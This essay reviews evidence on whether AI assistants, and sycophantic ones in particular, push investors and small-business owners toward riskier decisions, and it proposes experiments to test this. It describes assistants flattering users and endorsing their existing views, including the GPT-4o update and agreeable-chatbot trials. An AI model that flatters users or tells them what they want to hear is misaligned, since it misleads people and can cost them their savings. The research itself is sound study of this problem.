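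This is some evidence that an AI's support can make people's investment choices more extreme, at least when the AI actively argues for one side. A reanalysis could look only at people who first leaned toward the risky fund and heard Gemini argue for it, since they come closest to an eager investor with an agreeable assistant.

### Following advice from a person or an AI

The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) describes an experiment in which 7,771 Canadians divided a hypothetical $20,000 among stocks, bonds or similar investments, and cash. They were classed as conservative, balanced or growth investors based on their answers to three questions about their age, their attitude to risk and when they would need the money.

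Most participants then received a suggested portfolio from a human adviser called Alex, an AI tool called Kai, or Alex using an AI tool. Some suggestions followed standard principles, while others were deliberately bad, such as a portfolio with 75% in stocks for conservative investors. A control group received no suggestion.

People followed the AI about as closely as they followed the human adviser. They seemed to follow the human with an AI tool slightly more closely, but the difference did not meet the Ontario Securities Commission's standard for statistical significance. The quality of the advice had a clearer effect on how much people put in stocks. These averages combine all three kinds of adviser:

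| Investor type | Share in stocks with no suggestion | After a sound suggestion | After an unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 28% (suggested 20%) | 45% (suggested 75%) |
| Balanced | 41% | 47% (suggested 60%) | 35% (suggested 20%) |
| Growth | 57% | 63% (suggested 80%) | 50% (suggested 15%) |

Bad advice led conservative investors to put about $2,000 more of their $20,000 in stocks than the control group did. But it led growth investors to hold less in stocks, so bad advice does not always increase risk. Across the six comparisons, people moved about one-sixth to one-half of the way from the control group's average to the suggested share in stocks.

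Participants ended up much closer to the sound suggestions than to the unsound ones, but the sound suggestions were also closer to what people chose without help. A fairer test of whether participants could recognize bad advice is how far they moved as a share of the distance to the suggestion. Conservative investors moved 47% of the way toward sound advice and 25% of the way toward unsound advice, and balanced investors moved 32% and 29%. People may have been somewhat able to tell good advice from bad, but they still gave the bad advice considerable weight. The comparison is slightly weaker because those who received sound suggestions took part about three months before the others.

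Kai gave everyone in the same category the same suggestion, whatever they already believed, and participants could not discuss it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agreement between Kai and its users. It also used imaginary money, so participants had less reason to question a poor suggestion than they would with their own savings.

The Ontario Securities Commission also asked participants about their real use of AI. About a third had used an AI application in the past year, and 29% of those users, or roughly one in ten participants, had used one for financial information or advice. More than 90% of this group said AI had influenced their financial decisions to at least a moderate extent.

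## Field data on investors and business owners who use AI

Most experiments on users last minutes and put a few dollars at stake. Market records, forum posts and business accounts cover larger sums and longer periods, but they rarely include what an AI told anyone. These studies mostly compare people who had an AI tool with people who didn't, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the information, speed and encouragement a tool provides. None of the studies of AI users varied how agreeable the assistant was or measured overconfidence before people began using it.

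### How many investors use AI, and for what

Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 retail investors and found that 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Many of these users had only tried it, while about a third (15% of the whole sample) used it at least weekly. Just over half of the sample came from Public, a broker whose app has its own chatbot, so these figures probably overstate use among investors in general.

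Other surveys found lower rates of AI use. The trading platform eToro reported in *One in ten retail investors using Chat GPT-style AI* (2023) that 11% of retail investors used AI to manage their portfolios, and Katanich (2025) puts eToro's later figure at nearly one in five. In June 2026, YouGov surveyed 854 Americans who invest without a financial adviser, and 14% said they used AI tools to learn about investment products or strategies.

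Most questions investors ask AI assistants seem to contain little opinion for the assistant to agree with. In the survey by Blankespoor and colleagues, the most common uses were interpreting financial data (44% of users) and defining financial terms (41%). The researchers also sorted more than 40,000 questions that customers had asked Public's chatbot. The most common type was a request for explanation, such as "How healthy are their margins?", which doesn't reveal whether the customer wants to buy. But an investor who is already enthusiastic about a stock may discuss it with ChatGPT instead, and Public's logs would not include that conversation.

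*How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.7 million stock-related questions from one of China's largest AI platforms. People were more likely to keep using the platform after concise answers that correctly indicated which way a stock would move. A company that optimized for return visits in this setting might therefore be rewarding accuracy as well as agreement. Users' later questions also became more specific and borrowed financial vocabulary from earlier answers, which could mean that they understood more or only that they were imitating the language of the answers.

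The overall sentiment of the AI's answers matched same-day stock returns, especially when users had rated the answers highly. Wu, one of the researchers, told CUHK Business School that the AI echoes existing market sentiment and does not independently move trading. An assistant that echoes market sentiment will often agree with many investors, even if its answers don't depend on what any of them believes.

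Investors who use AI feel more confident. In the YouGov survey, 54% of them were very or extremely confident about managing their investments, compared with 35% of all self-directed investors, which implies about 32% of those who did not use AI. Only about 120 people in the sample used AI, so the 54% has a margin of error of roughly nine points, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

YouGov notes that AI may have made people confident, or confident people may be keener to try AI. AI users were also younger on average. Nobody compared users' confidence with their returns, so the survey cannot show whether any of that confidence was misplaced. Blankespoor and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that overconfident investors may not bother with AI because they see no need for help.

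### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

ChatGPT outages, like Robinhood outages, are natural experiments, so they avoid the problem that people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. If trading drops whenever ChatGPT is down, and nothing else has changed, people were probably using it to trade.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?* that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. The drop was roughly 6% on the New York Stock Exchange across eight outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, their university in Singapore. Trading fell more in companies that had just released news. It also fell more in companies with many short-term institutional owners, which suggests that professionals were using ChatGPT too.

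Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, concentrated on small investors. The method has four steps:

1. Find every full ChatGPT outage that overlapped US trading hours. There were 21 in 2023 and 2024, and they lasted from 16 to 390 minutes.
2. Split each outage into five-minute intervals and pick out small investors' trades in each stock. Brokers often get these customers a price a fraction of a cent better than the market's, so a purchase at $19.998 probably came from a small investor.
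3. Take the same minutes of the day from the previous five trading days as a comparison.
4. Estimate the effect of the outage with a regression.

The regression for trading is:

trading = α + β × Outage + γ × controls + ε

Outage is 1 during an outage and 0 otherwise, so β is the change in trading when ChatGPT is unavailable. The controls include recent returns, company size and the number of analysts who follow the stock. Small investors made about 65 trades in the average stock every five minutes. During outages, they made 4.1 fewer (β = −4.1), a fall of 6.3%, and the number of shares they traded fell by 5.6%.

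Excluding days with company news, or outages that coincided with major economic announcements, barely changed these results. A further check dated each outage one day early, which should have shown no effect. The estimates were not statistically significant, but they were negative, and one was close to significant. Some of the apparent effect may therefore come from unusually busy comparison days.

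Investors also seem to be influenced by the content of the answers. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that used AI to judge whether information about companies was positive or negative. After ChatGPT's release, retail trades began to align with the AI's judgments, and this alignment weakened during outages. This is evidence that ChatGPT influences trades, but following a chatbot's interpretation of the news is very different from hearing it endorse a view one already holds.

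### Informed trading or overreaction

Both outage studies found that prices moved less while ChatGPT was down, and that each trade had a smaller price impact, meaning it pushed the price less far. They explain this in nearly opposite ways:

| Change during outages | If AI-assisted trades are informed | If AI-assisted trades are an overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Less trading | Investors lose a tool for digesting news | Investors lose a prompt to trade |
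| Smaller price impact | Fewer trades come from people who know something | More small investors trade against recent price moves, which absorbs other people's orders |
| Lower volatility | Less new information reaches prices | Fewer people make the same mistake at once |

Cheng, Lin and Zhao favor the first explanation. They also found that AI-assisted trading made stock prices more informative in the long run, which would be surprising if that trading were mostly noise. Ecker and colleagues found that heavier AI use was associated with more signs of informed trading.

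Xiaoxue He argues that small investors were overreacting, based on how prices moved after they traded. Suppose small investors rush to sell a $100 stock and it drops to $99. The price should stay near $99 if they knew something, but drift back toward $100 if they overreacted. In normal times, heavy selling by small investors preceded lower prices over the next 15 minutes and higher ones three to five days later, which fits overreaction. The reversal was weaker during outages, but most of these differences were statistically significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%.

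The March 2026 paper found no reversal after heavy buying. In slides from a conference that June, heavy buying during ChatGPT outages preceded significantly lower returns over three days than heavy buying at other times. That would mean people chose their purchases better with ChatGPT than without it. The difference was clear at only one of the seven time horizons, so it could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that ChatGPT was encouraging reckless purchases.

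Investors who sell a stock they own usually reduce their risk, so an AI that made them sell too readily would make them too cautious. The claim about overconfident users mostly concerns buying, borrowing and concentrating investments, but the evidence of overreaction comes from none of these.

The two explanations may apply to different stocks. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that outages reduced trading most in stocks with recent news, while Xiaoxue He found less overreaction in companies with more recent events. An assistant could help people understand an earnings report but give them all the same superficial answer about a company with no recent news.

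### Market volatility and investors' own risk

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* reports that market-level volatility, the part of price movement that all stocks share, fell by 27.5% during ChatGPT outages. Company-specific volatility fell by only 12.1%. Within industries, a single common movement accounted for 14.1% of the variation in stock returns during outages and 20.8% at other times. The paper's explanation is that ChatGPT gives many people the same view, so their errors no longer cancel out.

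A 5.6% fall in small investors' trading seems too small to explain a drop that large. Professionals also lost access, which could explain some of it, and the comparison days could explain more. The sample has 1.56 million observations, but observations from the same time share the same market-level movement, so this result rests on 21 outages. One of them began at 12:41 p.m. on March 20, 2023, lasted until the market closed and made up about 9% of all the outage time. Its comparison days came from the week before, when the market was turbulent after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Excluding outages that coincided with scheduled announcements would not remove that week from the comparison.

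The evidence that investors herded is also less direct than the volatility figures suggest. Trading was no more one-sided when ChatGPT was available, although the balance between buying and selling was steadier. The paper measures disagreement by unusually high trading volume rather than by asking investors what they thought, since people who disagree have more reason to trade with each other.

The paper acknowledges that its data include no ChatGPT conversations and no trades from individual accounts. It covers one AI provider and only stocks that small investors trade actively. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, by LeCompte, describes a newer study by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that adds outages of Claude and Gemini. Including more providers would help account for investors who switch to another assistant, but it would not supply the missing conversations.

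Market volatility is also the wrong measure for a claim about users' behavior, because it describes how much prices moved, not how much risk anyone chose. For example, a saver who holds a broad index fund through a volatile afternoon has made no new decision.

Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and a study by Even-Tov and colleagues, cited by Xiaoxue He, examined investors who lost access. Their holdings became more correlated with one another and their portfolios more volatile, but their abnormal performance did not change. This suggests ChatGPT had been helping investors diversify, much as the advice in *AI Financial Advice* would. ChatGPT could still have encouraged a minority to gamble, which average results might not show.

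ChatGPT could reduce the risk in each person's portfolio and still make the market more volatile. If a million people swap their own favorite stocks for the same 20, most of them will be better diversified, but they will also be more likely to buy and sell at the same time.

### AI-written posts on two investor forums

People can also use AI to persuade other investors. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Finance in the Age of AI*, compared two places where this happens. Seeking Alpha is a stock analysis website whose editors screen every article. Reddit's r/WallStreetBets is a lightly moderated forum, popular with small investors and known for reckless bets. Peng and colleagues ran more than 130,000 articles and posts from June 2022 to December 2024 through GPTZero, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be AI-written.

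AI-written text preceded calmer trading on one platform and wilder trading on the other:

| | Seeking Alpha | r/WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Trading volume over the following days | −2.0% of a standard deviation | +10.5% of a standard deviation |
| Volatility over the following days | −3.0% | +11.4% |
| Odds of a lottery-like return the same day | No clear link | +57% |
| Comments on a fully AI-written text | 6–7% fewer | 7–9% more |

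A lottery-like return here means a stock's best day in 21 trading days, with a gain in the top tenth of the market. If a stock normally had a 2% chance of such a day, 57% higher odds would raise that chance to about 3.1%. Volume and volatility also change little, by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

Peng and colleagues conclude that a platform's rules and its users' motives, not the technology, determine whether AI helps markets or encourages speculation. The contrast between the two sites does show that AI-written text doesn't always excite investors. But the sites also differ in their editors, writers, readers and favorite stocks, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the rules.

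A buying craze could also cause both the AI-written posts on r/WallStreetBets and the wild trading that followed, and the stock might have soared without the posts. AI use there was 46–55% higher than average after periods of heavy buying by small investors. This is less of a worry on Seeking Alpha, where editors typically take 10 to 14 hours to review an article, so its author cannot be reacting to the price on the day it is published.

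The forum results point to a kind of agreement that sycophancy tests tend to miss. Someone who already owns a stock can ask an AI for a rousing case for buying it and get one because they asked. The writer may become more convinced, and so may readers who own the same stock. Comments under AI-written texts were about 10% less varied in sentiment on both platforms, so doubtful readers had less dissent to find. Still, Peng and colleagues observed posts and prices, not which stocks the writers and readers owned.

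### Whether the tool itself inflates confidence

Xiaoxue He suggests that AI may increase individual investors' overconfidence as well as coordinate them, and cites two experimental studies. Both measured how people judged their own abilities after using a tool, which market data cannot measure.

Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, tested whether chatting with an AI makes people feel more capable even when it doesn't flatter them. In the first experiment, 264 accounting students answered questions about two companies' earnings. Some could chat with an assistant called FinGPT. Others saw the same answers as fixed text, and a third group had no AI. Afterward, everyone rated how well they could analyze a company without outside help, and took a quiz on the two companies:

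| | No AI | Fixed AI answers | AI chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated ability without help (1 to 11) | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.69 |
| Quiz score out of 10 | 4.62 | 6.65 | 6.05 |

Students who chatted with the AI rated themselves highest but learned less than those who read the same answers. Croom argues that steering a conversation makes people feel in control of the result, so they credit themselves with some of the AI's ability. This form of overestimation doesn't require the assistant to agree with them, so it could explain a survey finding that AI users are unusually confident even if their assistants often contradicted them.

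The effect was small, and the evidence for it is modest. The difference between chat and fixed answers was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A second experiment, with 120 students, found a similar difference that narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test.

In the third experiment, the only one that bears on risk, 389 people with investing experience considered buying stock in a fictitious company. After harder questions, those who chatted felt better able to evaluate the company than those who read fixed answers (8.48 against 7.89). Overall, the two groups barely differed in their willingness to invest (74.5 against 71.8 out of 100), and the gap could easily be chance.

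Croom nonetheless concludes that chatting increases willingness to invest, because people who felt more able were also more willing. But the experiment randomly assigned the chat, not the feeling of ability, so liking the company might have made people surer of their analysis. The study is therefore better evidence that chatting raises confidence than that confidence raises willingness to invest.

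*The Double-Edged Mind*, an experiment with 374 people, found that access to a chatbot made people more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, and strengthened their tendency to look for confirmation. The added risk was not necessarily excessive.

The other study Xiaoxue He cites is about access to stock price data, not AI. *Tech-Enabled Financial Data Access, Retail Investors, and Gambling-Like Behavior* (Havakhor, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined what happened when Yahoo closed a free bulk download service for stock prices in May 2017. Within a month, small investors' trading in their favorite stocks fell by 8.6–10.5%, and the purchases they still made did better. The effect mostly disappeared over a longer window, probably because people found other sources of data.

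Havakhor and colleagues then gave 282 traders, recruited mainly through Reddit, a $3,000 budget to divide between cash and 100 disguised stocks. One group could look up companies one at a time. Another could also see the five best performers of the past year, and a third could also download a spreadsheet of price histories. The list of top performers had no clear effect. Compared with the first group, those with the spreadsheet put about $174 more into stocks and ended up about $111 worse off after four weeks.

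They also became more overconfident on all three of the study's measures. They ranked themselves higher against other investors, gave narrower ranges for their forecasts, and were less willing to hand their money to an index fund or an automated adviser. Having more facts made them more confident but not better investors, as one would expect if people mistake a lot of price data for insight. An AI that helps users find patterns in old prices might have the same effect.

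Unlike the AI studies, this experiment measured two forms of overconfidence before people received the tool and recorded how much they put into stocks, which is a better measure of risk than trading volume. Its data might show whether people who began overconfident reacted more strongly, although the main results report only averages. However, participants did not keep their gains, and bonuses went to the top fifth of performers, which rewards gambling.

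### Robo-advice

A robo-adviser is a program that builds a portfolio by formula, usually without a conversation. Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied one at an Indian brokerage in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019). Clients who had held only a few stocks diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and earned more. Those already well diversified gained much less and traded more.

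The tool also weakened several costly habits among clients in both groups: selling winners while holding on to losers, buying stocks that had just gone up, and trading whichever holdings had done best or worst.

The people with the riskiest portfolios benefited most, whereas one might fear that an agreeable assistant would harm them most. The tool uses a formula, which does not praise a client's favorite stock and recommends selling it when the calculation supports a sale. But clients chose whether to use the tool, and investors who are certain they will beat the market seem unlikely to hand decisions to a formula. The result shows that automated advice can reduce risk for people who will accept it, but not whether the same people would have listened to a chatbot they could argue with.

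### An AI adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues describe a field experiment they ran with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

On average, the AI adviser had no clear effect on revenue and profit. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did about 15–20% better with it than without it, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses had been struggling did about 8–10% worse. The claim about overconfident users needs this kind of interaction effect, in which the AI's effect depends on who uses it, and this experiment found one in real businesses using random assignment.

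An early version of the paper suggested that struggling owners did worse because they asked the AI for help with harder problems. A later version found that struggling and stronger owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, and attributed the gap to which suggestions they picked and how they carried them out. If so, the AI could leave weaker owners worse off without flattering them more than stronger ones. A long list of plausible suggestions can hurt an owner who can't tell which ones suit the business.

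Poor business performance doesn't measure an owner's overconfidence. The owner of a struggling shop may know exactly how badly it is doing, and a successful owner may think she can't fail. Lower profits also don't show whether an owner took more risk, since cautious changes can lose money too. Researchers could use the WhatsApp conversations to count how often the AI endorsed a plan the owner had already proposed, and check whether those were the plans that lost money.

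## Measurements and field studies that could test the claim

No single study has measured people's overconfidence, varied how agreeable their assistant was, and recorded the risks they took with their own money. Researchers have done each of these separately, and several brokers now connect AI assistants to customers' accounts, so a direct test has become more practical.

### Overconfidence before any advice

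A 20-question quiz on money and investing, plus a few questions about the quiz itself, could measure all three forms of overconfidence. It should mix easy and hard questions, because difficulty affects how people misjudge their scores. One investor's results might look like this:

| Form | What she believes | How she did | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | She got 15 answers right | 11 right | 4 answers |
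| Overplacement | She beat 80% of participants | She beat 55% | 25 points |
| Overprecision | Each of ten ranges has a 90% chance of holding the answer | 5 of the 10 ranges held it | 40 points |

Participants should take the quiz a week or two before the experiment and not learn their scores, since a low score might make them more cautious. They should also choose between gambles with known odds, which would show how much risk they like to take when they don't have to estimate the odds.

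Quiz scores depend partly on luck, so someone who usually gets 13 answers right but scores 11 on a bad day will look more overconfident than she is. A second quiz would let researchers estimate how much of each score is noise.

Differences in knowledge are a bigger problem, because people who know little have more room to overestimate themselves. If an agreeable assistant mainly harms people who can't spot a bad suggestion, as may have happened to the struggling business owners in Kenya, it will seem to harm overconfident people even if overconfidence isn't the cause. Researchers should also test whether the assistant's effect depends on quiz scores.

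### Agreement, flattery and accuracy

A single sycophancy score would hide which part of an assistant's behavior matters. Experts don't agree on what such a score should include either. Cheng and Reshidi cite a survey in which experts considered sycophancy a significant problem but disagreed substantially about which behaviors count. Researchers should record at least three things separately:

- **Supporting arguments.** This is the share of the assistant's arguments that favor the user's first leaning, which Conlon and Schwardmann had a language model count.
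- **Flattery.** Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, measure "social sycophancy," which means going too far to protect a user's desired self-image. Tests that only check for agreement with false statements miss it. An assistant could treat someone as a shrewd investor without endorsing any particular claim.
- **Accuracy.** An assistant that rejected everything would never flatter anyone, but it would be useless. Sinha, in *SycoBench-600*, tests whether models accept users' correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

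Cheng and Reshidi's definition is useful for numerical answers. An answer is sycophantic if it is closer to the user's belief than the model's best estimate is, and exaggerated if it is farther. Suppose a user expects a stock to return 10%, and the model estimates 6% when it doesn't know her opinion. An answer of 8% would be sycophantic and 4% would be exaggerated, so an assistant that often contradicts users is not necessarily honest.

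Researchers also need to score conversations, because the same assistant can treat two people differently. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found almost no sycophancy when users asked questions instead of stating views. An overconfident investor may be more likely to announce that a stock will double than to ask whether it is a good buy. An assistant's memory of its users could widen the difference. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that information about the user made the models more emotionally supportive, while its effect on their independence from the user's views depended on the model's role.

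Overconfident people might take more risk because AI tools agree with them more, because they react more strongly to agreement, or both. An experiment could isolate their reaction by giving everyone the same scripted answers. Letting participants write their own messages would show the combined effect, which is closer to real use.

### Risk, with turnover kept apart

Brokerage records can supply several measures of risk, but each can mislead:

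| Outcome | How to measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | How much the current holdings would have swung over the past few years | Actual swings also rise when the whole market is turbulent |
| Leverage | Total investments divided by the customer's own money | The customer may have borrowed elsewhere |
| Concentration | The sum of the squared share of each holding | A broad fund looks like one holding unless researchers count the stocks inside it |
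| Options use | The largest plausible loss on options, as a share of the account | Some options insure a portfolio against a fall |
| Loss relative to a benchmark | The account's return minus that of a broad, low-cost fund | A lucky gamble looks like a good decision |

Turnover belongs in a separate table, because it measures trading and not risk.

Researchers also need to know about a customer's other savings. Someone who puts $1,000 into a volatile account and keeps $100,000 in an index fund has taken much less risk than someone who puts in all their savings.

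Realized losses are a noisy measure because customers often own the same stocks. If thousands of people in one group buy Nvidia, their returns on it are effectively one observation. An experiment can avoid this by using investments with known odds. Researchers could then use the standard portfolio rule to calculate the best share of each person's money to invest, and count anything above it as excessive.

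### The test and its sample size

The claim about overconfident people can be written as an equation:

outcome = a + b × agreeable + c × overconfident + d × (agreeable × overconfident) + ε

Agreeable is 1 for people with the agreeable assistant and 0 for those with a neutral one. Overconfident is 1 for people who were overconfident beforehand and 0 for everyone else, and ε covers other influences. Suppose the average shares in a risky fund are:

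| | Neutral assistant | Agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Not overconfident | 40% | 43% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 63% |

Here a is 40, the share for people who are not overconfident and have a neutral assistant. Agreement adds 3 points for people who are not overconfident, so b is 3. Overconfident people hold 15 points more with a neutral assistant, so c is 15. Agreement adds 8 points for them, 5 more than for the others, so d is 5. The claim concerns d, which would be zero if the last figure were 58%.

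The equation should cover only people who were already leaning toward the riskier choice, because agreement should push cautious people the other way.

Detecting d takes far more people than detecting an average effect. Studies usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of finding an effect of a given size if it exists. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number needed in each of two equal groups is:

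n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and δ is the effect in standard deviations (SD). Detecting an average effect of 0.1 SD requires about 1,570 people per group, or 3,140 in all.

If the effect is 0.15 SD in the overconfident half of the sample and 0.05 SD in the other half, the difference is again 0.1 SD. But researchers have to estimate two effects, each from half the people, and subtract one from the other. That takes four times as many people, or about 12,500 in all. If only half of those who sign up lean toward the riskier choice, the study has to recruit 25,000.

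Better measurement can reduce this number. Splitting people at the median overconfidence score treats someone just above it the same as someone at the extreme. If the scores follow a bell curve and the effect rises steadily with them, using the full scores would cut the 12,500 to about 8,000. But if half the variation in the scores is noise, that doubles to 16,000. Having each person make several decisions, as Conlon and Schwardmann did, would also reduce the number.

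Three forms of overconfidence and five measures of risk allow 15 versions of the test. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant-looking result would still be 54%, so researchers should choose one main version in advance. Overplacement and portfolio volatility would be a reasonable pair, since overplacement has the better record of predicting investors' trading and volatility measures risk directly.

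### An experiment on the training itself

Most experiments on users change an assistant's instructions. They can show what agreement does to people, but not whether optimizing for approval makes assistants agreeable enough to matter. A test of the whole chain would vary the training:

1. Researchers make two copies of one model. They train one to give accurate answers, and the other to give accurate answers that also earn a thumbs-up from users.
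2. They measure supporting arguments, flattery and accuracy in both.
3. They randomly assign people to one of the two versions or to no assistant. People without an assistant get the same basic facts and the same amount of time.
4. Participants say which way they are leaning, then invest a few hundred dollars that the study provides and that they can keep.
5. Researchers record participants' confidence, their beliefs about the odds, and the risk they take over several weeks.

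Comparing the two assistants shows the effect of training on approval. A third group with no assistant shows whether using each one is better or worse than deciding alone. Naveed and Fain had no group without an assistant, so they could not tell whether the AI had made people more confident. With three groups, testing d in each comparison would take about 18,750 people.

Training on approval might also make answers longer or more cheerful. If the two versions affected risk-taking differently, a follow-up could vary only the arguments or only the praise to find out which caused the difference.

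The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues is a useful model for a study's length and control groups. Its results also suggest measuring more than confidence. Participants normally preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the agreeable chatbot than among users of the neutral one. In the statistical analysis, feeling understood accounted for about 59% of this difference, and greater certainty did not explain it. An investor who asks an assistant instead of her sister may miss an objection her sister would have raised, even if the assistant never made her more confident in the plan.

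### The MIT project

Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo at MIT are running the study closest to this design. According to LaMontagne, the team first measures sycophancy in leading models, then tests how far people's opinions shift when they use assistants with different levels of it, and finally examines the quality of people's decisions. The team randomly assigns participants and asks them about their starting confidence and how much sycophancy they notice.

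The project is partly about reliance, or how much weight people give to AI answers. Some people accept them uncritically, while others dismiss useful advice. The team thinks someone with little confidence or expertise might benefit from relying more on a sycophantic assistant, while someone who already relies on AI too much might not. An assistant could, for example, give a nervous new employee more encouragement and an experienced manager "facts and no fluff."

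This hypothesis concerns an interaction effect, so the data could help test the claim about overconfident users if the team also scored people's performance and included decisions about risk.

LaMontagne reports no results. On December 1, 2026, Cheng and Reshidi cited a working paper by the team and Harang Ju that measures how sycophantic leading models are in substance and tone. This measurement corresponds to the first stage but does not show how sycophancy affects people's decisions.

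### What brokers' AI connections could record

Until recently, investors had to carry a chatbot's advice to their broker themselves, so the conversation and the trade left separate records. Several brokers now connect the two. PYMNTS's *Retail Investing Opens Up to AI Assistants* compares their approaches:

| Broker | What the AI can do | What its records might show |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood (from May 2026) | An outside AI agent trades in a separate account | Customers' instructions and the resulting trades |
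| Scalable Capital (from August 2026) | ChatGPT, Claude or Grok proposes trades, and the customer confirms each one | Which proposals customers accept |
| Interactive Brokers | Its own tool answers questions about the customer's portfolio | Questions and answers, then trades the customer makes alone |
| Public | Its own agent follows standing instructions, and customers can also connect Claude | The conversation with Public's own agent as well as the trades |

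Robinhood (2026) tells customers that its support staff can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. Such a record might show whether the customer named a stock to buy or asked the agent to find a good one. At launch, agents could trade only equities, with options, crypto and futures to follow, so early data would contain little about the riskiest products.

Scalable's confirmation step is especially useful because it separates the AI's suggestion from the customer's decision. Suppose an assistant proposes putting $5,000 into a stock the customer mentioned and $5,000 into a broad fund she didn't. If customers confirm 80% of the first kind of proposal and 30% of the second, they are mostly using the AI to carry out their own ideas.

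Some of the risk in these accounts will not come from the AI agreeing with the customer. *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* (Hong, 2026) describes a test in which the investment firm Elm Wealth gave four AI models historical newspaper front pages and had them make simulated trades. Claude beat human players in 76% of about 200 sessions and ChatGPT in 63%, but the models' average stock positions were 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a fall of just over 8% would wipe out the account. The models took these risks with no customer to agree with, so a study of brokerage data would have to record whether the customer or the AI chose the size of each trade.

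### Randomized access inside a brokerage

A broker could offer an AI connection to randomly chosen customers, or introduce it to different groups at different times, and then compare the portfolios of customers with and without access. Brokers also have years of earlier records for each customer. If past volatility predicts half of the variation in later volatility, adjusting for it halves the number of people a study needs.

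The main threat to the study is low use. Suppose 10% of customers who receive access use the AI, and it changes their risk by 0.1 SD. The average change across everyone with access is then 0.01 SD, so the study needs 100 times as many people as it would if everyone used it, or about 157,000 per group. Testing for an equally large difference in effect between more and less overconfident users would take about 1.25 million people in total, and Scalable has only a little over a million customers. Comparing only those who chose to use the AI would be much easier, but would bring back the problem that they differ from everyone else.

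Randomizing access also tests the effect of the whole tool, not just its agreeableness. Researchers could better isolate agreeableness by waiting until customers had connected an assistant, then randomly varying how it behaved. Public could do this with its own agent. Robinhood and Scalable don't control the outside models, but they could randomly add information to a proposed order, such as how much of the customer's money would be in one company. That would test whether seeing a fact that weighs against the order reduces risk, and whether the effect is larger for overconfident people.

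A staged rollout can also bias the results if the broker starts with volunteers or its most active customers, who may differ from those who get the tool later. At the German bank, the launch date depended on the customer's type of phone, which is closer to random assignment.

### Model updates and outages

A sudden change in how readily an assistant agrees with users could reveal the effect of agreement without an experiment. The GPT-4o update seems ideal because it made ChatGPT more sycophantic for nearly everyone, and OpenAI then reversed it. Researchers could compare customers who used ChatGPT with customers who used other assistants, before and after the update, and check whether those with high overconfidence scores reacted more.

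The main threat is that something else happening at the same time could explain the result. The full update was also in place for little more than a weekend, which leaves at most one day of stock trading. Cryptocurrencies trade on weekends, so crypto accounts might be more informative. A change that lasted months would be better, if the AI company published the date and its own measurements of how the model's behavior changed.

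Outages are more frequent than changes that make an assistant less agreeable, but they only show what happens when people lose the assistant entirely, including its facts and warnings. Linking outages to individual accounts and earlier overconfidence scores would still improve on the existing market-wide studies by showing which investors stop taking risks when ChatGPT is down.

### Chat logs linked to trades

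If customers consented, researchers could match their conversations with their trades. They could then check whether customers took more risk after an assistant supported their ideas, and whether overconfident customers did so more often.

The main threat to validity is that an investor's excitement could cause both the AI tool's agreement and the trade. An investor who has already decided to buy may write an enthusiastic message, receive an enthusiastic answer, and then buy. Comparing her with a doubtful investor would make the tool's answer look more influential than it was.

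Researchers could use the randomness in AI answers to test whether supportive answers lead to riskier decisions. They could resend a user's opening message to the same version of the model 20 times. If an average of 62% of the arguments in those replies supported the user's idea, but 75% did in the reply the user originally received, the extra 13 points would be mostly luck. Comparing people who by chance got unusually supportive answers with those who got unusually critical ones would be close to a randomized experiment. This would work only for the first answer, because the user's reactions shape the rest of the conversation. Researchers would also need any information the assistant had stored about the user.

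People who agree to share their chats may also be unusual. PYMNTS reports that the heaviest users, who use AI for at least 27 different tasks a month, make up 10% of consumers, while 53% of people don't use AI.

### Consent, privacy and control of the data

Giving investors a more flattering assistant would be hard to justify if researchers suspect it will cost them their savings. Researchers could instead give half of the volunteers a less agreeable version and the rest the ordinary product, so that nobody faces more sycophancy than they already do. The study should also cap losses and stop early if one group does much worse.

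Asking for consent can distort the results because people who know that a study is about flattery may start to discount the flattery. Researchers could tell participants that the assistant's style will vary, without saying which version they have, and explain the details afterward.

A conversation about money can reveal a divorce, an illness or a lost job. Robinhood warns that data shared with an outside AI provider leaves Robinhood's security system and falls under the provider's terms. The broker therefore has the trading records, but the AI company may have most of the conversation.

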